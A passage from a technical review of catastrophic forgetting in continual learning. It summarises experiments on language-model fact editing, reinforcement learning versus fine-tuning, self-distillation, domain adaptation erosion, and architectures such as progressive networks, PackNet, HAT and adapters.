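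The benefit of continual backpropagation seems to depend on a long sequence of tasks. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity may not decline at all over a small number of tasks. When Cho and colleagues tried the method on their ten tasks, it scored 70.5% with 200 stored images per class, against 73.6% for their own method. It also does not stop gradient descent from overwriting old tasks, since it changes only which units are available for new learning. A network that has to learn and retain thousands of tasks would need something like continual backpropagation in addition to replay.

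## How much language models forget under repeated training

Most of the experiments so far used small networks that learned to label images. A large language model has a wide range of abilities from pretraining, and nobody can list every old task that further training might make it worse at. It can also answer the same question correctly in many ways, so there are many ways for it to learn a new task, and some damage its old abilities more than others.

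### Twenty invented facts

A single fact is about the simplest thing a model can learn. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught twenty invented facts, one at a time, to Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 LoRA adapter and added it into the model's weights before training on the next. All twenty updates therefore ended up in the same weights, unlike in a system that keeps its adapters separate.

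The study compared two kinds of training data. One repeated a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in a scenario, and contrasts with common knowledge. The test questions were new to the model, and some required it to use the fact, for instance to say whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepted only right answers, while lenient grading also accepted replies that stated the fact without answering the question.

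Right after the model learned a fact from repeated statements, its lenient score was 26 to 28 points above its strict score. It could often recite the fact but not use it, and eight times as much training on the same statement didn't fix this. When the model was trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

After the twentieth fact, strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. The original model scored 91% under lenient grading when the fact was in its prompt.

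A further experiment by O'Neill and colleagues contradicts the idea that varied examples store a fact more firmly. They wrote one fact into the model, then ten others, choosing the type of training data separately for the original fact and the later ones. They repeated this with 24 different original facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after the ten later facts, in per cent.

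| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact: repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Original fact: varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

O'Neill and colleagues found that training on varied examples of the later facts raised retention of the original fact by 37.6 points on average, while varied examples of the original fact made no clear difference. Retention therefore depends mainly on how destructive the later training is. Variety may not fully explain the gain, because training on one repeated statement also changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and they did not control for this.

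The researchers also tried to keep the facts from interfering with each other by using O-LoRA, an existing method that penalizes a new adapter for responding to the same input directions as earlier ones. The penalty reduced the overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. But across three runs, it didn't clearly improve accuracy on questions that required applying or combining facts, which was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it.

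Two random sets of 16 directions in a model of this width would overlap by about 0.006, so there was little overlap to remove. Separating the adapters from each other may also be the wrong aim. In the two-weight model, changes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both alter the answer for task A's input of (1, 1). Gradient projection avoids this by keeping each new change at right angles to the directions that affect old answers, whereas O-LoRA only keeps it at right angles to old changes.

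Training on the twenty facts also made the model worse at other tasks. Even with varied examples, its accuracy on 100 general questions about mathematics, knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. This is a harsh test, because most of the invented facts contradict what the model already knows, but nearly 19 points is a lot to lose for twenty facts. This general damage may also explain some of the forgetting of earlier facts.

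### Lost knowledge and lost access

A network can give a wrong answer and still retain the knowledge needed for the right one, as the fast relearning in Hetherington and Seidenberg's network showed. Researchers can check for this more directly in a language model by measuring the probability it assigns to a sentence it no longer produces.

O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of one sentence stating each fact and measured how much it rose between the original model and the point right after the model learned the fact. Among facts taught by repeated statements, they found 54 cases in which the model ended up failing every question about the fact. In these cases, a median of 69% of the gain remained. A model's answer depends on which continuation is most probable, so an old fact can remain much more probable than it was before training and still be less probable than a newer one.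 That seems to have happened here, since 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later.

Zheng and colleagues introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in 2025 for cases where a model's score on an old task falls because the model no longer applies knowledge it still has. Some of the best evidence for such cases comes from experiments that bring back the old behaviour without retraining, two of which O'Neill and colleagues describe. Kotha and colleagues (2024) suggested that fine-tuning, meaning further training of a pretrained model, biases the model's inference about which task it has been given. They found that old behaviour returned when they made the prompts less like the fine-tuning data. Sun and colleagues (2025) restored performance by adding the beginning of a line of reasoning to the prompt, or even a meaningless string of text. A meaningless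 string can't supply missing knowledge, so the ability must still have been in the weights.

The log-probabilities are weaker evidence. They show that a trace of the fact remains, but nobody has shown that the model could recover correct answers from it. Part of the remaining gain may not be specific to the fact, since training on a series of odd statements could make other odd statements more probable.

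If a model has lost access to an ability, a different prompt or a little retraining may restore it, but if the knowledge itself is gone, someone has to supply the old data again. Until the model is repaired, its users get equally wrong answers in both cases.

### Reinforcement learning and the distance a model moves

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model questions with finished answers and makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much the two methods make a model forget.

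The experiments compared reinforcement learning, with rewards only for success, and supervised fine-tuning. They used a version of Qwen 2.5 with three billion weights, trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model trained to pick up a can. Because forgetting depends on settings such as the step size, the comparison covered dozens of models per method and used the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, the language models improved at the new task while their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but caused substantial forgetting. In mathematics, even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

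Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer y:

KL divergence = Σ new(y) · log [new(y) / old(y)]

Suppose a model sees a handwritten 4, and any even digit counts as correct. At first it answers "4" with probability 0.5, "2" with probability 0.1, and some odd digit with probability 0.4. There are many ways for it to become always right:

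| New behaviour | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Always "2" | log(1 / 0.1) = 2.30 |
| Always "4" | log(1 / 0.5) = 0.69 |
| "4" and "2" in the old ratio of 5 to 1 | log(1 / 0.6) = 0.51 |

The last is the smallest possible for a model that makes no errors. Reinforcement learning tends to end up near such a solution because it works with answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning follows the labels, and if the labels are "2", the model moves much further. Shenfeld and colleagues actually average over the old model's answers, not the new one's, but this ranks the three solutions in the same order, provided that no answer's probability falls to zero.

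In one test, a small network first learned to classify both digits and items of clothing, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. A single curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, regardless of the training method. For the language models, the figure was 71%.

They also worked out which labels would change the small network's answers the least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When they trained a second network on the answers of one that had learned by reinforcement, the second forgot no more than the first. This is good evidence that forgetting is reduced by which answers the model learns to give, not by reinforcement learning itself.

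In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used supervised training to teach a small model from 23 mathematics, code and instruction datasets of equal size. The more each dataset changed the model's answers, the more the model's scores on five other benchmarks tended to fall, with a rank correlation of −0.85.

However, this explanation has a gap because Shenfeld and colleagues measure the divergence only on the new task, which can't always reveal what happens to old ones. In the two-weight model, (3, 1) and (3, −1) give the same answer to task B, so by any measure based on task B's input they are equally far from the starting point, even though one ruins task A and the other solves it. The relationship in *RL's Razor* is therefore useful but not guaranteed to hold.

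### Two experiments in which reinforcement learning forgets

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make the same objection and derive a limit on forgetting from the old task instead:

loss of average reward ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the loss to 0.1, or ten percentage points. A divergence of 0.01 gives a limit of 1, which is already the largest possible loss. The formula is therefore too loose to predict forgetting, but it shows that forgetting depends on the model's behaviour on old inputs.

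Luo and colleagues also criticise earlier tests. One study used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so the model might have seen similar material in pretraining. Another relied on a single jigsaw task. They therefore built a sequence of five tasks for models that handle both images and text, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. All the datasets dated from May to October 2025.

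Both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting on this sequence of tasks. Many reinforcement learning methods include a penalty on the KL divergence for the current task, but the penalty did not prevent the forgetting and made the model worse at learning new tasks.

To reduce forgetting, Luo and colleagues use a method related to elastic weight consolidation. It treats the weights that changed most during earlier tasks as the important ones and penalises further changes to them, so it needs neither old data nor extra gradients. This works only if the size of a weight's change is a good indicator of its importance. Luo and colleagues derive a link between the two under simplifying assumptions and report that the method consistently reduced forgetting in models of three sizes.

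Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found forgetting without any change of task. They trained models on one fixed set of questions, drawn at random throughout. In the method they used, the model writes several answers to each question, and the credit for each answer is

credit = reward of the answer − average reward of the group

If all the model's answers to a question are right, every credit is zero and the question has no effect on training. Training on other questions can then overwrite what the model learned from this one. The model may eventually stop producing any correct answers to it, and then every credit is zero again, so the model can't relearn it.

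An average score hides these losses. For each question, Shen and colleagues recorded the model's best success rate so far and how far the current rate had fallen below it. This "unrecovered loss" resembles the measure of forgetting that Chaudhry and colleagues used for whole tasks. The change in the average score is then

net gain = gain at each question's best point − unrecovered loss

When a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights trained on mathematics, it gained 28.2 percentage points and lost 17.5 of them, for a net gain of 10.7. With replay of earlier correct answers, it gained 22.1 points and lost 4.5, for a net gain of 17.6, and final accuracy was 41.3% instead of 34.4%. Some of the measured loss is probably noise, because the best of several imperfect measurements tends to be too high. But this affects both runs, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

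A separate experiment suggests that forgetting depends partly on the order of the training data. Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order led to more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons. In one, on programming tasks, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. Final accuracy was lower with the original order in four of the six comparisons.

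In reinforcement learning, the model writes its answers during training, so they can't be shuffled in advance. Shen and colleagues used replay to get a similar effect, which reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. The exception was a type of number puzzle on which the model largely stopped learning within 150 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, so it had little to forget. Its final accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 58.6% with replay.

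The three sets of experiments look for forgetting in different places.

| | Training | Where they measure forgetting | Result with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | One new task | Mostly unrelated general benchmarks | Very little, and much less than with supervised training |
| Luo and colleagues | Five tasks in a row | Earlier tasks in the sequence | Catastrophic forgetting |
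| Shen and colleagues | One fixed dataset | Individual questions of the same kind | Up to 17.5 points lost, much of it avoidable with replay |

These papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. *RL's Razor* reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but a model trained with reinforcement learning could still forget a lot over a long sequence of tasks. Broad abilities from pretraining may also be harder to lose than a skill the model has just learned from a few thousand examples. The later experiments do rule out relying on reinforcement learning alone to prevent forgetting as a model learns task after task.

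### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many tasks have only examples of good ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) try to get a similar effect from examples alone. Their method uses the fact that a language model can often follow an example in its prompt without being trained on it.

The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question together with an example answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. Because the student writes the answers itself, it trains on the kind of text it already produces. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes gradually too.

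This works only if the example makes the teacher much better without making it very different. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues checked both conditions on tool use with a seven-billion-parameter model. The model chose the right tool call for 42% of requests without an example and for all of them with the matching example. The teacher's answers had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

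They then trained one model on three tasks in turn. With self-distillation, the model learned each task without forgetting the others, while with supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each task dropped once it started training on the next. But three tasks is a short sequence, and the reinforcement learning experiments are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating to longer ones.

Some theory also supports self-distillation. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) treats reasoning as a path through a graph and proves that, in this simplified setting, self-distillation can keep old solutions. Supervised fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero if they conflict with the new task. But self-distillation has no built-in limit on how far the student moves. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the original version as the most plastic choice, because it treats the teacher's answer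 as the complete target, however far away that is.

Self-distillation works poorly when the model is weak. Koh and colleagues tested it on models with between 0.5 and 3 billion weights. Self-distillation averaged 44.1% on new tasks, compared with 52.2% for supervised fine-tuning, but it caused less forgetting. On 14 benchmarks of older abilities, it lost a little over one point, while supervised fine-tuning lost 2.3. When these small models rewrote the training examples, only about 60% of the rewritten answers were correct.

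Koh and colleagues instead have a somewhat larger model from the same family rewrite the examples. They discard rewrites with wrong answers and use the rest for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This raised the score on new tasks to 56.4% and lowered the score on old tasks by only about one point. The student never trains on its own answers, which again suggests that what matters is how close the training answers are to the student's own.

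Self-distillation can reduce forgetting, but better training data can reduce it more, at least for facts. In the experiment with twenty invented facts, O'Neill and colleagues also tried a teacher that had each new fact in its prompt. Accuracy on earlier facts was 13% when the student trained on the teacher's answers and 27% or 31%, depending on the loss, when it trained on its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning on varied examples reached 46%.

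### Slow erosion in large models

Companies often take an open model already trained to follow instructions and train it further for their own field. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of this in *CapTrack*, using seven models with 4 billion to 80 billion weights. They trained the models on legal or medical material and compared them with the originals on 28 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover knowledge and reasoning, default habits such as answer length, and reliability in following instructions or using tools.

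Ordinary knowledge tests miss much of the damage. After training on legal data, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. After supervised training on legal data, the Gemma models' tendency to attempt a task with incomplete information fell by 54.9% because they increasingly refused. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

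Supervised fine-tuning made the measures worse by 12.66% on average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, made them worse by less than 3%. DPO's loss compares the model's probabilities with the original model's, which may help keep the two close, although DPO doesn't require the model to write its own answers during training.

The averages include changes of habit as well as lost abilities. Llama models' answers became 35.8% less wordy after supervised fine-tuning, which some users might welcome. Some of the losses also look more like lost access to knowledge than lost knowledge. Llama models got 13.5% worse at following instructions after supervised fine-tuning, but after subsequent DPO they were only 1.7% worse than the original models.

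Simple precautions didn't prevent forgetting. Half of the data for supervised fine-tuning was already general material, and replacing the legal data with a general collection gave no consistent improvement. Thede and colleagues also tried LoRA, but the higher ranks that taught the model more about law also caused more forgetting.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a much larger project at the same company, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information and news. They started with Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights, and adjusted the values expressed in its answers. They then trained it on 200 billion tokens of text, then on preferences, and finally by reinforcement learning, using CapTrack throughout to check for damage. In their experience, forgetting in large models is more often "a slow erosion of specific capabilities" than an abrupt collapse,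 which is rare and easier to detect.

The long training on text carried the greatest risk of forgetting, even though roughly a third of the material was replayed general data. Lower learning rates, shorter training and LoRA each protected old abilities but weakened new learning by about as much. Training hard and then averaging the resulting weights with those from before the stage worked better. Chen, Parker and colleagues also left out a separate supervised fine-tuning stage because it caused rapid forgetting even with a broad mixture of data.

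The table shows some of the results, as percentages, for the original model, the model after its values were adjusted, and the finished model.

| Benchmark | Original | Values adjusted | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 24.8 | 24.2 | 28.5 |
| GDPval (office and professional work) | 89.4 | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 88.1 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 91.4 | 92.4 | 89.9 |
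| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 33.8 | 34.0 | 33.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 54.0 | 47.7 | 48.3 |

Most old abilities survived, and some improved. The clearest loss is on Terminal-Bench, where the score fell from 54.0% to 48.3%. The test has only 89 tasks, so the drop is about five tasks and on its own could be chance. But a smaller model that went through the same process fell from 45.2% to 40.5%, which makes a real loss more likely. In both models the whole drop had appeared by the end of the adjustment of values, before the long training on legal and news text. Chen, Parker and colleagues had designed that first step to change the model's behaviour as little as possible, and the model's average over 18 other benchmarks changed by no more than about a point.

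## Storing a separate model or set of weights for each task

Most of the methods so far let new training change the old weights and try to limit the damage. A designer can instead freeze the weights a task uses once training on it ends, and store any new weights the next task needs separately. This makes forgetting impossible, but the new task may gain nothing from the old one.

### What freezing guarantees

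Suppose a system answers task j with a function f(x; θ), where θ is every number used in the calculation apart from the input x. If later training doesn't change θ, the same input always gives the same output. In the notation of the accuracy table, R(i, j) = R(j, j) for every later task i, so forgetting and backward transfer are both exactly zero, however similar or different the tasks are.

θ includes more than the weights that gradient descent adjusts. Many deep networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network with running averages of recent data. Those averages can drift while every weight stays fixed, and the old task's answers then drift too. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, can also change a weight whose gradient is zero.

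Freezing a model guarantees only that its function stays the same, including its mistakes. Later learning can't improve that function, whereas it did improve GEM's performance on earlier rotated-digit tasks. Freezing also doesn't help the system select the right model for an input. A stored model that tells 0 from 1 will still answer "0" or "1" when given a 7. A stored model can't help with a new task unless the design lets that task draw on it.

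There are five common designs, and they differ mainly in what they let a new task inherit.

| Design | Stored for each task | Shared between tasks | What a new task can inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | A whole network | Nothing | Nothing |
| Copies saved during sequential training | A whole network | Nothing, once saved | The latest weights, as a starting point |
| Progressive network | A new column of layers, with connections from older columns | The older columns | Any feature that an older column computes |
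| Masks inside one network | A list of the weights or units to use | Weights that earlier tasks claimed | Those weights, as fixed parts |
| Adapters on a frozen base model | A small set of extra weights | The base model | The base model, but nothing from other adapters |

### Independent models and saved copies

Independent models cannot use what the others learn. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that this prevents positive transfer as well as interference, and they suggest that a system should separate only unrelated information. In practice, the models often start as copies of one pretrained network, so each benefits from the pretraining but not from training on the other tasks.

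Knowledge can pass from earlier tasks to later ones if a single network trains on the tasks in turn and the designer saves a copy after each. In the two-weight model, the saved copies are (1, 1) for task A and (3, 1) for task B. An independent model trained on task B from zero would end at (3, 0). Both solve task B, but the saved copy still has w₂ = 1 from task A. If task C then has input (0, 1) and target 1, the network with weights (3, 1) produces the correct output before any training on C.

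However, the new task inherits only what remains in the latest weights. If task 2 overwrote something that task 9 could use, it still exists in the first copy, but task 9 doesn't start from that copy. Task 9 could start from an older copy, but Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) point out in *Progressive Neural Networks* that this requires knowing in advance which earlier task is most similar to the new one.

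### Progressive networks

Their alternative lets a new model draw on all the stored ones. A progressive network begins as an ordinary network, which forms the first column. When a second task arrives, the designer freezes that column and adds another beside it with random weights. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it and from the corresponding layer of every older column. If h(i, k) stands for the signals at layer i of column k, then

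h(i, k) = f[ W(i, k) · h(i−1, k) + Σ U(i, k, j) · h(i−1, j) ], summed over the older columns j < k

W holds the new column's own weights, U holds the connections from older columns, and f sets negative values to zero. Training changes only the newest column's W and U. The connections run only from older columns to newer ones, so new columns don't affect what older columns compute.

Suppose the first column is the two-weight model with weights (1, 1). The new column for task B receives x₁, x₂ and the old column's output, x₁ + x₂. For task B's input of (1, 0), these three values are 1, 0 and 1. Gradient descent from zero gives them weights of 1.5, 0 and 1.5, so the new column outputs 3, half of which comes from the old column. The old column still outputs 2 on task A. The new column would output 4.5 on task A's input, so the system must select the right column for each task.

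Rusu and colleagues tested progressive networks on video games using reinforcement learning. They measured the average score over the whole of training, so both faster learning and better final play raise the result. The table gives the mean across games, with the median in brackets, as a percentage of the score of a single network trained only on the target game.

| | Variants of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
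|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a network trained on another game | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| Two columns, the first one random | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| Two columns, the first one trained on another game | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |

The random first column is a control because it adds as many weights as a trained column but no knowledge. It did worse than a trained column in all three sets, so the gain doesn't come from size alone. In the mazes, a few levels account for most of the benefit, since the mean is 491 and the median only 115. On Atari, two columns did about as well as fine-tuning, but the progressive network keeps the earlier skill that fine-tuning destroys. Adding a third column raised the Atari mean to 140, and a fourth raised it to 141.

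Old features can also harm a new task. Eight of the 12 Atari games benefited from earlier columns, but two did worse than with no earlier learning. The worst results came when the new column relied completely on the old columns' visual features. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the old features may have led quickly to a mediocre solution, or have been good enough to reduce further exploration.

*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) puts a gate on each connection from an older column to the new one. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the older column's signal. The gates are learned along with the new column's other weights, so training can reduce the signal from an unhelpful column. The connections are low-rank, as in LoRA, which makes them much smaller.

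On 12 simulated robot-arm tasks learned in sequence, this version succeeded 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 90.3% for separate networks and 77.4% for plain progressive networks. The plain version trailed separate networks only because it never succeeded on two of the tasks. On the other ten, it averaged 92.9%, against 90.7% for separate networks. But the plain version beat separate networks on only five of the 11 tasks where it could use older columns. Ungated connections therefore helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and they apparently blocked learning on two.

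However, the results for single tasks are noisy. On the first task there are no older columns, so all three designs should be the same network, yet their scores ranged from 87.3% to 96.7%. The average over 12 tasks is more reliable than the score on any single task, but it comes from only three runs.

Inheritance seems to matter most when data are scarce. Kushawaha and colleagues also trained new columns for other robot arms on 10 to 50 demonstrations, and these columns beat networks trained from scratch on the same number of demonstrations in every case. For the first of these tasks, columns from the earlier simulator supplied 42% of the new column's signal with 10 demonstrations and 25% with 50.

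### Masks inside one network

A progressive network grows with every task. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) instead keeps the network at one size and divides its weights among the tasks. After training on the first task, it sets the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, briefly retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy, and then freezes them. Training on the second task changes only the zeroed weights, but the network still uses the frozen ones in its calculations. PackNet then prunes the second task's weights to make room for a third task.

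For each task, the system stores a mask, which is a list of the weights that the task uses. Applying the mask sets the weights trained for later tasks to zero, which restores the network exactly as it was after it learned the task. Mallya and Lazebnik also freeze the biases and everything in batch normalisation after the first task, since the mask covers only the weights.

A network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, both 1 before pruning, shows how this works and how it can fail. If task A keeps only w₂, retraining raises it to 2, which gives the right answer for the input (1, 1). Task B can then get the right answer for its input, (1, 0), by raising w₁ to 3. But if task A keeps w₁ at 2 instead, task B's output stays at 2, because w₁ can't change and w₂ has no effect on that input. A rule that keeps the larger weights gives no reason to choose w₂ over w₁, because the two were equal before pruning.

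In the main experiment, Mallya and Lazebnik started with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and added three smaller tasks. The table gives error rates in per cent, with 75% pruning at each stage.

| | New output layer only | Learning without forgetting | PackNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4 | 39.2 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Birds | 36.8 | 30.4 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
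| Cars | 56.4 | 23.0 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Flowers | 20.5 | 15.2 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

PackNet nearly matched the accuracy of separate networks while using about a quarter of the storage. The initial pruning raised its ImageNet error by 2.5 points, but adding later tasks did not raise it further. With Learning without Forgetting, the error on old tasks kept rising with each new task.

Later tasks have fewer weights to work with. With 50% pruning at first and 75% after that, about 67 million weights were free for the first added task, 50 million for the second and 37 million for the third. The error on cars was 16.0% when cars came first, 18.3% when second and 19.9% when third. The third task could use everything learned by the two before it, but this evidently didn't make up for having fewer free weights. Most of the earlier learning that helped probably came from ImageNet.

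Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, let each task learn its own mask. Their method, HAT, masks whole units, not single weights. For each task and unit it learns a number e and multiplies the unit's output by

a = σ(s · e)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. During each pass through the data, s rises to a large value, which pushes a towards 0 or 1. When a later task trains, HAT multiplies the gradient of the weight between units i and j by

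1 − min(aᵢ, aⱼ)

with each a set to the highest value that any earlier task gave that unit. A weight therefore stays fixed if earlier tasks use the units at both ends. If no earlier task uses one of the two units, the weight can change safely, because the old masks switch that unit off. HAT also penalises a task for claiming unused units but not for reusing old ones, which encourages sharing.

A weight is fully protected only when both of its mask values are 1. If both are 0.9, a tenth of the gradient gets through and performance on the old task can change. Serrà and colleagues treat partial protection as an option for designers who want to reuse weights and can accept some forgetting.

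"Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task" compared methods on eight image datasets in random order, with the same total number of weights for each method. On its scale, 0 means as good as joint training on all the tasks and −1 means no better than guessing. HAT, the paper's own method, scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11 and ordinary training −0.66. The paper calls this measure a forgetting ratio, but progressive networks can't forget, so their shortfall must come from learning the tasks less well to begin with. They use a separate column of weights for each task, and each column had to be small to keep the total size equal.

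HAT eventually runs out of free units. Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, used HAT to train a small network on 50 versions of the handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, and it had used nearly all the network's capacity by about the eighth version. In a sequence of 20 tasks, HAT lost only 0.1 points of accuracy on earlier tasks, but its accuracy on new ones was 30.5 points below that of separate models. Its final average accuracy was 67.6%.

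AdaHAT gives up the guarantee against forgetting to make room for new tasks. It lets training change weights that earlier tasks use, but multiplies their gradients by a small factor, which is smaller for weights that more tasks use and larger when free capacity is short. Earlier tasks lost 14.7 points, but new ones came within 2.5 points of separate models, and the final average rose to 79.9%. The factor is at most about a hundred-thousandth for weights already in use. So much forgetting may still have occurred because the optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's steps by the usual size of its gradients, which may undo much of the reduction.

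On 20 tasks made from photographs, HAT lost 45.6 points on earlier tasks despite its masks. Other figures for the same experiment suggest a loss of perhaps 25 points, which is still a lot for a method meant to freeze what it has learned. One possible cause is batch normalisation, a standard part of the deeper network that Wang and colleagues used for this experiment, because HAT's rule protects only the weights between units.

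### Adapters on a frozen base model

Adapters avoid this competition for space by giving each task its own small set of new weights. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, added them to BERT, a pretrained language model, before LoRA existed. Their adapters sit between the model's existing layers. Each one compresses a signal of d numbers to m numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the original signal. This takes

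2md + d + m

weights, or about 132,000 if d is 1,024 and m is 64. The adapter's weights start near zero, so at first the model behaves almost as if the adapter weren't there.

Houlsby and colleagues found that adapters averaged 80.0 points on nine language tasks, compared with 80.4 for fine-tuning a full copy of the model on each task. Each task added weights equal to 3.6% of the model, so the model and its additions for all nine tasks took 1.3 times the space of the original, compared with nine times for the full copies. On 17 other tasks, adapters averaged 73.3% and full copies 73.7%. The researchers also trained separate values for some of the model's normalisation settings on each task. These values have to be stored with the adapter to reproduce the model's earlier behaviour on that task exactly.

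They describe the result as "perfect memory of previous tasks" because the tasks do not interact. This separation also limits what a new task can gain from earlier ones. *I2I* (2023) notes that adapters trained independently on different datasets transfer nothing to each other, and proposes initialising new adapters from earlier ones. The high scores in the BERT experiment therefore show how useful the base model was, not that any task helped another.

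Freezing the adapters guarantees the same answers on old tasks only if the system still uses the same adapters for them. If it adds the outputs of several adapters, a new one can change the total even if the old ones are unchanged. In the two-weight model, the base (1, 1) plus a frozen correction of (2, 0) solves task B, but adding another correction of (1, 0) for a later task changes the answer from 3 to 4. *Brainstacks* (2026), which combines frozen adapters, therefore also uses gradient projection to keep each new adapter out of the directions that are important for the old ones.

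### Do stored models add up to better features?

The designs above all preserve old answers, but they don't necessarily make the system a better starting point for tasks it hasn't seen. In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) set out to measure this kind of improvement, which they call knowledge accumulation.

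An image network can be divided into a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer called the head, which turns the features into an answer. Some earlier researchers found that sequential training ruins the answers but barely harms the features. Linear probing tests the features alone by freezing the backbone, training a new head on all of a task's training data and measuring its accuracy.

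Hess and colleagues divided MiniImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained a network from scratch on 19 of the tasks in turn and kept the last for testing. In every test, the network chose only among the five classes of one task. They repeated the experiment with five random divisions of the classes.

#### Relative forgetting

Hess and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy on a task by the amount that the model gained when it trained on that task. For task j, after n further tasks,

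relative forgetting = [R(j, j) − R(j+n, j)] / [R(j, j) − R(j−1, j)]

where R can be either the accuracy of the network's own answers or the accuracy of a new head. A value of 1 means that the whole gain has gone.

The following invented figures show why the division matters.

| | Before the task | Just after | Several tasks later | Drop | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own answers | 20% | 85% | 22% | 63 points | 63 / 65 = 0.97 |
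| A new head on its features | 65% | 85% | 67% | 18 points | 18 / 20 = 0.90 |

The features were already good before the new task, thanks to earlier tasks, and they later lost nearly all of what the new task had added. Looking only at the size of the drop makes them seem far more robust than the answers. Hess and colleagues also found in the real network that, except for the first few tasks, the features lost about as large a share of their gains as the answers did. They call this loss feature forgetting.

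#### Leaving one task out

For the first tasks, however, much of the improvement in the features seemed to last. To find out why, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task removed, and compared how well the two networks' features worked for that task. Because the second network never trained on the task, it can't have retained anything specific to it.

Right after training on the first task, the network that had seen it led the one that had not by 23.4 points, but by the end of the sequence the lead was 0.1 points. For the sixth task, the lead shrank from 13.2 points to 1.0. So the features that seemed to survive from early tasks were ones the network could also have learned from the other tasks. Across the first nine tasks, the final lead ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 points. Training on a task may therefore have had a small lasting benefit, but for most tasks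 the uncertainty was about as large as the lead.

#### Saved copies against one network

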